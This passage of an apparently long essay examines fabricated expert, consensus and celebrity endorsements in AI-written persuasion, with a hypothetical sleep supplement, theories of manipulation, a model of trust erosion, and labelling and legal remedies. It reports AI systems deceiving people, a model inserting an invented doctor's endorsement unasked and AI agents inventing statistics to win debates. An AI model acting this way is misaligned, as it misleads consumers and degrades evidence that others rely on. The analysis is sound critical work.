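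A study of this would need a realistic feed in which participants can ignore any post. Researchers would insert posts with a cue, an argument, both or neither, record how long each stayed on the screen, and ask about the claims the next day in a seemingly unrelated survey. They would have to include people who scrolled straight past the posts, because excluding them would again limit the sample to attentive participants.

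## What fabricated cues do to epistemic integrity

A customer who buys Velinoct because of an invented doctor may lose only the price of a bottle, or nothing if the capsule works. Many people would still object to how the seller made the sale. They might also worry that such advertisements will make real doctors harder to believe.

Both concerns are about epistemic integrity, which people have when they form beliefs by their own reasoning and give each sign of truth the weight it deserves. Their reasoning can include relying on others. A patient who follows a cardiologist's advice because cardiologists usually understand hearts is reasoning, and is giving the advice about the right weight. A community has epistemic integrity when the signs its members share, such as credentials, reviews and polls, accompany true claims much more often than false ones, and when members can find out that a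 sign is no longer reliable.

A person can have epistemic integrity even when their community lacks it. For example, a careful shopper on a website full of invented reviews can weigh every review correctly and still learn nothing about the product.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in principle resist. The paper calls AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs,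 so a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty may manipulate them without deceiving them.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Someone might use good arguments to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The outcome is harmful even though the process was respectful. Manipulation does harm through its process even when the outcome is good.

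This scheme is hard to apply to cues. El-Sayed and colleagues class false authority as deception and statements about what most people do as social conformity pressure, a manipulative strategy. They rate both as high-risk. But a true report that nearly all climate scientists agree is also a statement about a majority, and it may be the best evidence a non-scientist has. The list of tactics covers such a report, even though the definition can exclude it because the report need not damage anyone's decision.

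Philosophers and lawyers have looked for a more exact test. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. "Sufficiently" is deliberately loose. Without it, a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice would count as manipulative. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) more briefly defines manipulation as influence that does not respect this capacity.

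Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. Klenk's example is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, which manipulates buyers even if they know exactly what the agent is doing. Klenk adds that defining manipulation as hidden influence, another popular idea, puts the burden on victims, who would have to become better at uncovering tricks.

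*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes Robert Noggle's proposal that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. This account fits Dr Malloway well but not nagging, since a person who gives in to nagging may believe nothing false. Noggle has since argued that nagging and similar pressure make people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake.

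By Klenk's own test, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but its means were not chosen in order to show people good reasons. Klenk calls this indifference.

### Three endorsements

Three cases show where these tests give different results. In the first, a supplement works, most sleep specialists recommend it, and the seller accurately quotes one of them. In the second, the supplement also works, but the seller invents the specialist. In the third, the supplement is useless, and the seller asks 20 real specialists and prints the only favourable answer.

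| Case | Bypasses deliberation | Tricks the reader | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cue for a true claim | Often | No | Depends on why the seller chose it |
| False cue for a true claim | Often | Yes | Yes |
| True cue selected to mislead | Often | Yes | Yes |

A hurried reader may accept all three endorsements at a glance, so bypassing deliberation cannot be what separates the honest seller from the others.

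The honest quotation raises a problem for Klenk's test. Suppose the seller had software try ten advertisements and keep the one that sold the most, which happened to quote the specialist. Under the test, the advertisement is manipulative because the seller did not care about giving readers reasons, even though they received excellent evidence. The seller may deserve criticism for this attitude, but it is hard to see what the readers could complain about.

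When a seller invents a specialist to endorse a supplement that works, readers end up with a true belief about the product and a false one about who supports it. Sunstein holds that manipulation can leave people better off, as when someone manipulates you into buying a car you come to love. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the process is harmful even if the outcome is not. A reader who discovers that the specialist does not exist may also abandon the true belief and conclude that the supplement is useless.

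In the third case, every printed word is true, but the supplement seller's readers form a false belief because they assume the quoted specialist is typical. Sunstein gives a similar example of a campaign advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, to make the opponent look ridiculous and frightening.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat such cherry-picking as less risky than outright deception, but here it misleads readers almost as badly. With the earlier figures for a search among 20 specialists, a reader who starts at 20 percent should move only to 22 percent, but will move to 60 percent if they assume that the seller picked the specialist at random. If the specialist were invented, the reader should stay at 20 percent, only two points lower.

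The sentence "Sleep specialists recommend it" could appear in all three advertisements. Klenk similarly argues that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Software that reads only the text, like the coder that Akbulut and colleagues used on Gemini's replies, can therefore find a cue but often cannot determine whether it is manipulative.

### Does a cue wrong the reader?

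A simple argument condemns all persuasion by cues:

1. Authority, consensus and celebrity cues change beliefs by bypassing the reader's reasoning.
2. Anyone who changes a person's beliefs by bypassing their reasoning wrongs that person.
3. So anyone who uses AI to persuade people through such cues wrongs them.

The second premise draws on the idea, often associated with Kant, that we should reason with people instead of operating them like machines. A manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Claudia Mills, and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works.

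The main objection is that relying on experts and majorities is often reasonable. A person newly diagnosed with a rare disease cannot judge the medical trials alone. If they try, they may misread the statistics or trust someone who is confident but wrong. A specialist's opinion is what philosophers call higher-order evidence (evidence about what the direct evidence shows), and for most patients it is the better guide. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony without conscious thought because they trust the source, yet testimony is hardly manipulation. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that many mental shortcuts are good rules for reasoning, and that people can set them aside when they see a better way.

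This objection shows that the argument seems to work only because the meaning of "bypass" changes between its premises. A cue may bypass conscious deliberation, or it may bypass the person's ability to respond to evidence. Cues often bypass deliberation, but so does a trusted friend's advice, and giving advice wrongs nobody. Bypassing someone's ability to respond to evidence is more serious, but a reliable cue does not do that, because the cue is itself evidence and the reader is responding to it.

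The evidence on how people use cues is mixed. Motivated students gave a large poll more weight than a small one, so they were responding to the poll's quality. In the razor experiment, however, irrelevant fame swayed uninvolved students. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for celebrity endorsements than for expert advice.

The second premise has other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses people who dress up for an interview and anti-smoking campaigns that use graphic pictures. Both influence people partly by non-rational means, but neither seems clearly manipulative. Even philosophers who think there is always something wrong with manipulation usually allow that other considerations can outweigh that wrong, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

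Sarah Buss denies that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy, because a manipulated person still makes a choice. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On a view like Gibert's, inventing Dr Malloway might be wrong because it defrauds the customer, and a deepfake of a real doctor might also infringe that doctor's rights.

A narrower conclusion survives these objections. "Believe the specialist" is a sensible rule as long as specialists' recommendations depend on whether products work. A seller who invents a specialist, or keeps asking until one agrees, removes that connection while making it appear intact. The reader then reasons sensibly from false information to the conclusion the seller wanted. This fits Massimo Renzo's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulators exploit people's capacity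 to respond to reasons instead of disabling it. Parmer has a related worry that nudges, which change how a choice is presented, can lead even people who reason well to serve the designer's goals.

The wrong, then, is corrupting the evidence, whether or not the reader deliberates, so a careful reader who studies an invented page of credentials has as much cause for complaint as one who glances at a white coat. A seller who invents a clinical trial wrongs readers in the same way, although a trial is an argument and not an endorsement. The moral distinction is therefore between honest and dishonest evidence, whether it comes as a cue or an argument.

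A seller cannot justify giving an advertisement the voice of an invented doctor by pointing out that every message unavoidably influences readers through its source and tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a passenger on a crowded train. Some bumping is inevitable, but this does not entitle the passenger to push a rival for a job out of the door.

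Language models make it harder to assign blame. Suppose a seller asks a model for the most persuasive advertisement it can write and publishes the result without checking it, and the model has added an endorsement from Dr Malloway. The seller did not intend to deceive anyone, and many people doubt that the model has intentions. If manipulation requires an intention to trick, nobody manipulated the readers, but under Klenk's test the seller did, because the seller wanted whatever worked and did not care whether it gave readers good reasons. Marcia Baron similarly argues that manipulating someone requires only aiming to get them to do something and being reckless about the means. Klenk's test gave the wrong answer about the honest quotation, but it seems right here, where the seller's carelessness put a false endorsement in front of readers.

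### When anyone can print an endorsement

The argument about communities applies whether or not any reader has been wronged. People cannot check most claims for themselves, so they depend on informative signs. If fabricating a sign takes almost no effort, people with something to sell will add it to true and false claims alike. As fabrication spreads, the sign becomes less informative for everyone, including people who never buy from a dishonest seller.

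Suppose a genuine expert endorsement accompanies a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a reader who thought the claim as likely to be true as false should become 80 percent confident in it after seeing the endorsement.

Now suppose that fabricators supply an endorsement for half of all claims, whether or not the claims are true. The other half carry one only if a real expert gave it. The probability of seeing an endorsement becomes

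0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the claim is false

The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader's confidence in the claim should rise only to 60 percent. The table gives the results for other rates of fabrication. The last column assumes that half of all claims are true and shows how often readers would be right if they accepted every endorsed claim and rejected the rest.

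| Claims given a fabricated endorsement | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief after an endorsement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 75% | 77% |
| Half | 1.5 | 60% | 65% |
| Nine in ten | 1.07 | 52% | 53% |

At the highest rate, readers do little better than chance because the endorsement no longer contains the information they need. They have not become careless or gullible, and reasoning better about the endorsement would not help them.

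A missing endorsement is equally informative with or without fabricators. In both cases, a false claim is four times as likely as a true one to lack an endorsement, so the reader's confidence in an unendorsed claim should drop to 20 percent. But unendorsed claims become rarer as fabrication spreads, falling from half of all claims when nobody fabricates endorsements to one in twenty when fabricators add them to nine claims in ten.

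Readers who do not know about the fabrication will trust endorsed claims too much. When fabricated endorsements cover half of all claims, these readers will still be 80 percent confident in an endorsed claim, but only 60 percent of such claims are true, so they will be wrong twice as often as they expect.

Wary readers have the opposite problem. If they know the true rate of fabrication, they will be only 60 percent confident in a real specialist's recommendation, because they cannot tell it from the fakes. This is reasonable, but they lose most of what the specialist could have taught them. If they overestimate the rate and assume that fabricators cover nine claims in ten, their confidence will reach only 52 percent, and they will ignore even the evidence that remains.

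The calculation assumes that fabricators do not care whether a claim is true. They may concentrate on false claims, since a seller with a useless product has more reason to invent an expert. If they endorse 30 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, an endorsement, genuine or fabricated, appears with 86 percent of true claims and 92 percent of false ones. It is then slight evidence against the claim.

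Honest sellers may also stop paying for genuine endorsements. If a real specialist's review costs a company $5,000 and readers cannot distinguish it from an invented one, the company gains nothing by paying for it. Fewer genuine endorsements would then reach the public, making endorsements in general even less informative. But some fabricators might give up once readers stop responding, which would slow the decline. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

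There is good evidence that fabrication takes little time. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which Menz and colleagues used a public language model to write 102 misleading articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes, more than 17,000 words, in 65 minutes. The tools also produced 20 realistic images in under two minutes. In related work, Menz and colleagues had models add invented testimonials from patients and doctors, and citations that looked scientific.

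Readers may also struggle to recognise such material. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets about health and science. Participants judged false tweets by GPT-3, a model from 2020, true more often than false tweets by humans, and they could not reliably tell which tweets AI had written. Readers who cannot tell AI text from human text also cannot judge from the text alone how common fabrication is.

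But the calculation depends on the rate among claims that people encounter and consider, so invented endorsements that nobody sees do not change it, however many there are. The size of the harm to the community therefore depends on exposure and on how people react to it.

### Distrust of genuine sources

Some experiments suggest that synthetic media can make people less sure of what they see. In a 2020 study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom watched a version of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not convince more people that Obama had spoken the words, but they left more people uncertain. People who were uncertain reported less trust in news on social media. The study randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so the link between uncertainty and distrust may have other causes. Distrust of social media also differs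 from distrust of doctors or newspapers, and may be partly deserved.

General warnings can have a similar effect, even when no fake is involved. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in two survey experiments that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real political videos were fake, but no better at telling real videos from fakes.

Other results suggest that distrust does not spread so easily. In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who discovered that a citation was irrelevant did not trust later answers less. In the German experiment on climate messages, people who had read a false figure for scientific agreement recovered when they received the correct information. Both experiments were brief, so they provide little evidence about whether months of exposure to fabrications would slowly erode trust.

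A public figure can also exploit distrust by calling a real recording fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport, dismissing a genuine consensus cue as a fabricated one. The claim was easy to disprove because reporters and many other people had filmed the same crowd, but a recording of an event with only one witness would be easier to deny.

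Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read the politician's response. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but largely failed among those who had seen it on video, apparently because people still regarded video as hard to deny. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video became cheap to make, so video may now offer less protection against such false claims.

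The dividend can also arise without AI. Politicians denied true reports long before deepfakes existed, and in these experiments denials worked best against text, which anyone has always been able to invent. Better video fakes may mainly lower trust in video to the level people already give writing.

### The case against alarm

Sceptics accept that AI makes fabrication easy but doubt that this will change much. In a 2023 article on generative AI and misinformation, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful, and the few people who read many of them often look for stories that fit what they already believe. A thousand more articles would not create more readers or give this group more time to read. Better-written falsehoods would not spread much further either, because crude ones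 already satisfied the demand.

If the sceptics are right that people mainly want material that supports their side, an invented expert may just give them something to quote for a bad belief they already hold, and removing the expert would leave the belief in place. On this view, people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust when a mistake would hurt them, and they are least careful about politics, where one person's mistaken belief rarely harms that person.

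Distribution is a further obstacle. Baydili and colleagues stress that producing false content is not the same as spreading it or changing behaviour. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 mostly reached a small share of users and had no measurable effect on opinions. Chatbots also have difficulty reaching people. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of research made public up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues describe an estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as campaign videos of people. But getting voters to talk to a chatbot costs so much that chatbots cannot yet match the scale of broadcasting.

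A publisher's reputation may protect readers even where fabrications are common. People have always been able to invent quotations, so readers learned to check who published them. A medical association that printed invented endorsements would lose members and might face legal action, so it has reason to check them. Suppose fabricators get an endorsement into such a source for only 2 percent of claims. With the same genuine rates as before, the likelihood ratio is 3.7, and an endorsement there should still raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50 to 79 percent. False endorsements on social media, however many there are, do not reduce that figure as long as readers can tell the two sources apart.

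Sceptics can also point to the modest effects of cues in experiments. Claims of agreement added little to the persuasiveness of chatbots that already argued well, celebrity endorsements had no average effect on intentions to buy, and the propaganda site DC Weekly published more after it adopted AI but did not become more persuasive. Baydili and colleagues found little evidence linking AI-generated health misinformation, including deepfakes, to lasting changes in behaviour or harm to patients. One experiment found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, but it did not test AI-generated material.

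Frightening campaigns about fabricated endorsements can also make people distrust genuine ones. Suppose people meet 1,000 expert endorsements, of which 950 are genuine and 50 fabricated. If a campaign makes them reject an extra 10 percent of each kind, they avoid 5 fakes but lose 95 genuine recommendations. The campaign would be worthwhile only if believing a fake did more than 19 times as much harm as ignoring real advice. Where most information is sound, helping people trust it may do more good than making them suspicious.

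This is a strong case against the idea that AI has already ruined people's ability to know things, but parts of it are weaker when applied to fabricated cues. The argument about demand fits political news better than health. Someone who cannot sleep wants a remedy that works, not material to support their side, and has no reason to prefer an invented doctor to a real one. The Maldita.es investigation found accounts with tens of millions of followers in this market, although many followers may never have acted on the advice.

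Reputation helps readers judge a claim only if they can tell who is making it. A deepfake of a trusted doctor uses the doctor's reputation to spread a lie, which harms that reputation at no loss to the fabricator. Similarly, a seller's claim may gain credibility when a chatbot repeats it, because readers trust the chatbot. Fabricators who get their claims into chatbots' answers also have less need to find an audience, because users are already asking the chatbots questions.

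The evidence that these effects are small is also mixed. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which AI agents invented plausible statistics for debates tailored to the participants, and changed more minds than ordinary human arguments did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the statistics, because the human arguments also lacked the tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear gain from telling a model to fabricate, but their instruction barely increased the number of false claims. Neither study establishes how much a fabricated expert adds to a message's persuasiveness.

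The sceptics are probably right about sources that readers can identify and that would suffer for lying. The collective argument is stronger for anonymous reviews, unsolicited advertisements and short videos by unfamiliar "doctors", where senders risk almost nothing by inventing a cue, even if someone exposes it. To measure the harm there, researchers would have to record the endorsements people meet over several months, check how many are genuine, and ask those people how much they trust each source. A fall in trust would be harmful only where trust fell more than reliability did.

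## Labels, proof of origin and rules on false endorsement

Readers deciding how far to trust an endorsement can ask whether AI made the message, whether the named person or group really said what it reports, and whether the claim is true. These are separate questions, and a remedy may answer only one of them.

A seller could advertise Velinoct with three different videos. In the first, a real sleep physician has approved a script and let the seller use an AI version of their face to read it. In the second, the seller has made a deepfake of a physician who has never heard of the capsule. In the third, a human actor in a white coat reads a quotation that the seller invented.

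| Advertisement | Did AI make it? | Did a physician say it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved AI video | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfake | Yes | No |
| Actor with an invented quotation | No | No |

An accurate AI label would appear on the approved video and the deepfake but not on the actor's video. A viewer who treated the label as a warning would therefore distrust the approved video, which is the only genuine endorsement. The label also does not show whether Velinoct works, since a physician can sincerely recommend a capsule that does not work.

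A label can still be indirect evidence of fabrication if fabricators use AI more than honest sellers do. If 80 percent of false endorsements and 40 percent of genuine ones carry the label, its presence doubles the odds that an endorsement is false. Once honest sellers use AI as often as fabricators do, viewers can't use the label to judge whether an endorsement is genuine.

### What a label does to persuasion

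In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label makes readers more sceptical of a whole message. In 2024, they had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the text, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

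The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The study had no control group, so the persuasive effect may have been somewhat different, but this does not affect the comparison between labels. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant. If an AI label weakens such messages compared with no label, the reduction is probably less than a fifth of the average shift.

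The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people found the messages or whether they intended to share them. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so people had not simply missed it. Older participants were a possible exception, as their views moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues caution that factual, logical messages like theirs may persuade people regardless of who wrote them. The researchers had corrected errors by hand and left out named authors and institutions. The word "expert" in the AI label may also have acted as an authority cue and offset some distrust of AI. The experiment provides little evidence about Dr Malloway, since a doctor's recommendation has no force unless a doctor gave it, whereas an argument about importing medicines is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it.

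Experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky come closer to that case. People watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were warned that it was fake. The confession still influenced judgements of guilt, even among people who believed the warning. The experiments tested confessions rather than endorsements, but both are worthless as evidence if the person never spoke the words.

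A more specific label, such as "This physician does not exist", might work better than "Made with AI". Researchers could test this by showing people the same advertisement with no doctor, with an unlabelled invented doctor, and with that doctor under each of the two labels. Suppose 30 percent of people believe the capsule works when there is no doctor, and 36 percent when she appears unlabelled. If belief falls to 35 percent under the AI label and 31 percent under the specific one, the AI label has removed 1 of the 6 percentage points the doctor added, and the specific label has removed 5.

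Labels can also make unlabelled messages more believable. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Viewers who get used to AI labels may similarly assume that a doctor in an unlabelled message is real.

### When the truth comes out later

People often learn that an endorsement is fake after it has persuaded them. A reader who went from 20 to 50 percent confidence in Velinoct because of Dr Malloway's endorsement should return to 20 percent on learning that she does not exist. They might reasonably go lower, because sellers of useless products have more need to invent doctors.

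But the endorsement may also have changed how readers interpreted the rest of the message. In the answering-machine experiment, careful readers had more favourable thoughts about an ambiguous description when it came from a respected source. Someone who thought more favourably about magnesium because of Dr Malloway may keep those thoughts after rejecting her.

Belief may also recover with time. In the sleeper effect, a message that came with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, becomes more influential after a delay. Carl Hovland and colleagues first reported it among American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The film's effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

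Hovland's group first thought that people forget where a message came from. Later experiments showed that people could still name the source, so the researchers proposed that the link between message and source weakens. A person may remember both but no longer think of the source when the message comes to mind.

A true sleeper effect requires belief to rise over time. It would occur if 31 percent of people believed in Velinoct just after learning that its doctor is invented and 35 percent did a month later, while belief in a control group stayed at 30 percent. If the figure instead stayed at 31 percent while belief among people who never learned the truth fell from 38 to 33 percent, the gap between the two groups would narrow, but this would not be a sleeper effect because belief rose in neither group.

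Many attempts to reproduce the sleeper effect failed, and by 1974 some researchers were asking whether to abandon it. Others replied that the failed experiments had not met the necessary conditions. The message has to be persuasive by itself, the reason to doubt it has to suppress that persuasion at first, and that reason has to fade sooner than the message. Experiments that met these conditions in 1978 found the effect. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found it mostly when the reason to doubt came after the message. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found the same pattern, and a stronger effect in people who were able and motivated to think about the message. The effect therefore seems real, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

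Exposing a fake endorsement meets the condition about timing, since it happens after people see the message. It may not meet the condition about strong arguments, because the classic experiments discredited a speaker but not the speaker's arguments, whereas the Velinoct advertisement has little to persuade people without its doctor. A delayed rise in persuasion is more likely if the invented doctor made a convincing case, or if people remember that "a sleep doctor recommends it" and forget that she was fake.

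Showing the warning before the headline may not fully solve the problem. In a 2021 study by Rebecca Grady, Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus, belief in false headlines rose over two weeks even when the warning came first, though it rose less than when the warning appeared with the headline. They suggest that people had stopped connecting the headline with the warning. If so, people need to see the correction again when they next see the claim.

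### Warnings about the trick itself

A warning can prepare people for a type of deception rather than correct a single endorsement, which psychologists call inoculation. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested it against a petition supposedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who rejected human-caused climate change. Few of the signatories had any background in climate science, and some names were plainly false, including Charles Darwin's.

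The experiment had about 2,000 American participants. A message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, while the petition alone lowered them by about 9. Among people who saw both, estimates barely changed. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public about scientific agreement preserved a gain of about 6.5 points. A detailed warning that explained what was wrong with the petition preserved about 13 points, or two-thirds of the original gain.

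The detailed warning was about the specific petition that people were about to see, and nobody can write such a warning for every invented doctor. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker avoided this problem in another 2017 experiment. They used an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of physicians to explain the use of fake experts, then showed people the climate petition. The explanation neutralised the petition's influence, so people could apply a lesson about cigarettes to climate science.

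It is less certain how long such protection lasts. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues still found it after a week in a small 2020 experiment, but a customer may meet a fake doctor months after a warning. These experiments also tested misleading claims about real scientific agreement. People taught to check whether an expert's qualifications are relevant would not catch Dr Malloway, whose qualifications are relevant but invented.

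A good test of a warning label would also include genuine endorsements. If a warning cuts acceptance of fake doctors' endorsements from 60 to 30 percent, and of real doctors' endorsements only from 80 to 75 percent, people have become better at telling them apart. If both fall by 30 points, people have mostly become more distrustful of endorsements in general.

### Proving who said it

Proof of origin gives readers a reason to believe that a message comes from a particular person or organisation. For photographs and video, the best-known method is a signed record, such as the Content Credentials that some cameras and editing programs attach to files. The camera or program computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Editing software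 can add its own signed entries.

This works only while the record stays with the file. Platforms can strip it when they process an upload, and a screenshot does not preserve it. The signing device can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that had not come from an authenticated shot. Even a valid signature does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera can also sign a genuine recording of an actor pretending to be a doctor.

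A missing signature is weak evidence that a video is fake when most genuine videos also lack one. If 10 percent of genuine videos and no fakes carry signatures, a fake is only about 1.1 times as likely as a genuine video to lack one (1/0.9). This likelihood ratio would rise to 20 (1/0.05) if 95 percent of genuine videos carried signatures. Signatures therefore become much more useful as more honest publishers adopt them.

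European law requires hidden marks in AI-made material. In its guidelines on the law, the European Commission (2026) explains that a mark concerns how content was made, not who created it, and that marking should not process information about the creator. A mark therefore cannot confirm that a doctor gave an endorsement. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks but does not say that they must.

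A verified account offers a simpler check, because a reader can see whether the endorsement appears on the celebrity's own account. But the badge is reliable only if the platform checks who runs the account. In November 2022, when Twitter began selling its blue tick, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Hackers can also take over a real account, as they did in January 2024, when they used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account to announce a decision on Bitcoin funds that the agency had not yet made.

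Asking the named expert is often the most direct check, but the reader needs to find the contact details independently because a phone number in the advertisement may belong to the seller. A physician cannot answer thousands of customers, however, so no reply could mean that the endorsement is false or that the physician is too busy to respond. Doctors and celebrities could solve this by publishing a list of the products they endorse. A customer would still need to ask whether the seller paid for the endorsement or approached 20 specialists before one agreed.

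Consensus is harder to verify because no one person can confirm or deny a claim about "most users". A shop can confirm that a reviewer bought the product, which makes fake reviews more expensive, but a seller can refund the reviewer. A polling company can publish its questions and explain how it found its respondents, but this does not prove that the respondents were human. To check a claimed majority, a reader usually has to rely on someone with access to the underlying data.

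### American rules on testimonials

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fabricated endorsements took effect in October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) includes the rule's full text. A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the speaker exists, whether they used the product or what happened when they did. It also may not publish such a testimonial about its own product if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. The letter warns of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

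The rule fits the Luca Ferrant advertisement well, since it claims that a man who does not exist takes Velinoct on his travels. It does not matter that he isn't really famous, because the ban also covers ordinary customers and invented customer reviews. Another provision bans the trade in fake followers, likes and views when a buyer uses them to misrepresent their own influence for commercial gain.

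The rule applies less clearly to Dr Malloway. It defines testimonials by consumers and by well-known people who have experience with the product, but it has no separate category for experts, and she says she recommends Velinoct, not that she takes it. The statement "Most users say they fall asleep faster" has no named speaker. Both statements could still break the FTC Act, the older law against deceptive business practices, which covers much more than testimonials.

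Staff at the FTC have explained several other limits:

- The rule covers what happened to the speaker and not the speaker's opinion, so a celebrity who falsely claims to like a product does not break it.
- It mostly leaves out endorsements by organisations, although a company may not present a review body or seal programme that it controls as independent.
- It exempts websites that merely host customers' reviews.
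- It gives deceived customers no right to sue.

The rule allows AI avatars unless the testimonials they deliver are false. Using a celebrity's avatar without permission breaks the rule if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity really gave the testimonial.

Blaming a language model for adding a false testimonial unasked is a weak excuse for publishing it, because the standard covers sellers who "should have known" it was false. Courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations, however. FTC staff also advise businesses not to supply the words of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for thinking them true, which a seller lacks if they never checked whether the speaker existed.

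Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle than the rule's wording. MediaPost reports that in July 2026 the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. Investigators have to find out who runs such accounts before they can fine anyone. The rule also covers only goods, services and businesses, so it does not apply to an invented economist who supports a tax policy.

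### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is mainly about whether AI made something. Since 2 August 2026, it has required developers to put machine-readable marks in AI-made text, images, audio and video. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

People and companies that use AI professionally must also visibly disclose deepfakes. The European Commission interprets this term to include realistic depictions of people who could plausibly exist, so a video of an invented doctor can count, as can one of a real celebrity. The disclosure must be clear when someone first sees the video, and a note in the terms of use is not enough. Evidently creative or satirical works may carry a less prominent disclosure, but under the Commission's guidelines this exception does not cover a synthetic influencer who simply tests a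 sponsored product.

The duty to disclose is narrower for text. It applies to AI-written text only when someone publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, it does not cover advertising text that makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A written advertisement for a phone would therefore need no visible label even if it cited an invented expert, while the Velinoct advertisement might need one because it makes a health claim.

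Text is also exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking facts, not just correcting grammar. A proper review would show the seller that Dr Malloway does not exist. The duty also does not cover a chatbot's answer to a single user, because the answer has not been published.

The European Commission stresses that misleading advertising remains unlawful with or without a label, so labelling a false endorsement does not make it legal. Other consumer laws have to deal with whether a doctor really endorsed an advertised capsule and whether the capsule works.

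Article 5 of the same act bans some manipulation outright, and has done so since 2 February 2025. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
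4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The regulator's examples include an AI system that impersonates someone to stop people from making an informed judgement about that person's identity. A related ban covers systems that target older people with scams. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban on manipulation can apply even when nobody intends to manipulate. That would help with sellers like those in Klenk's account, who did not care how an advertisement worked.

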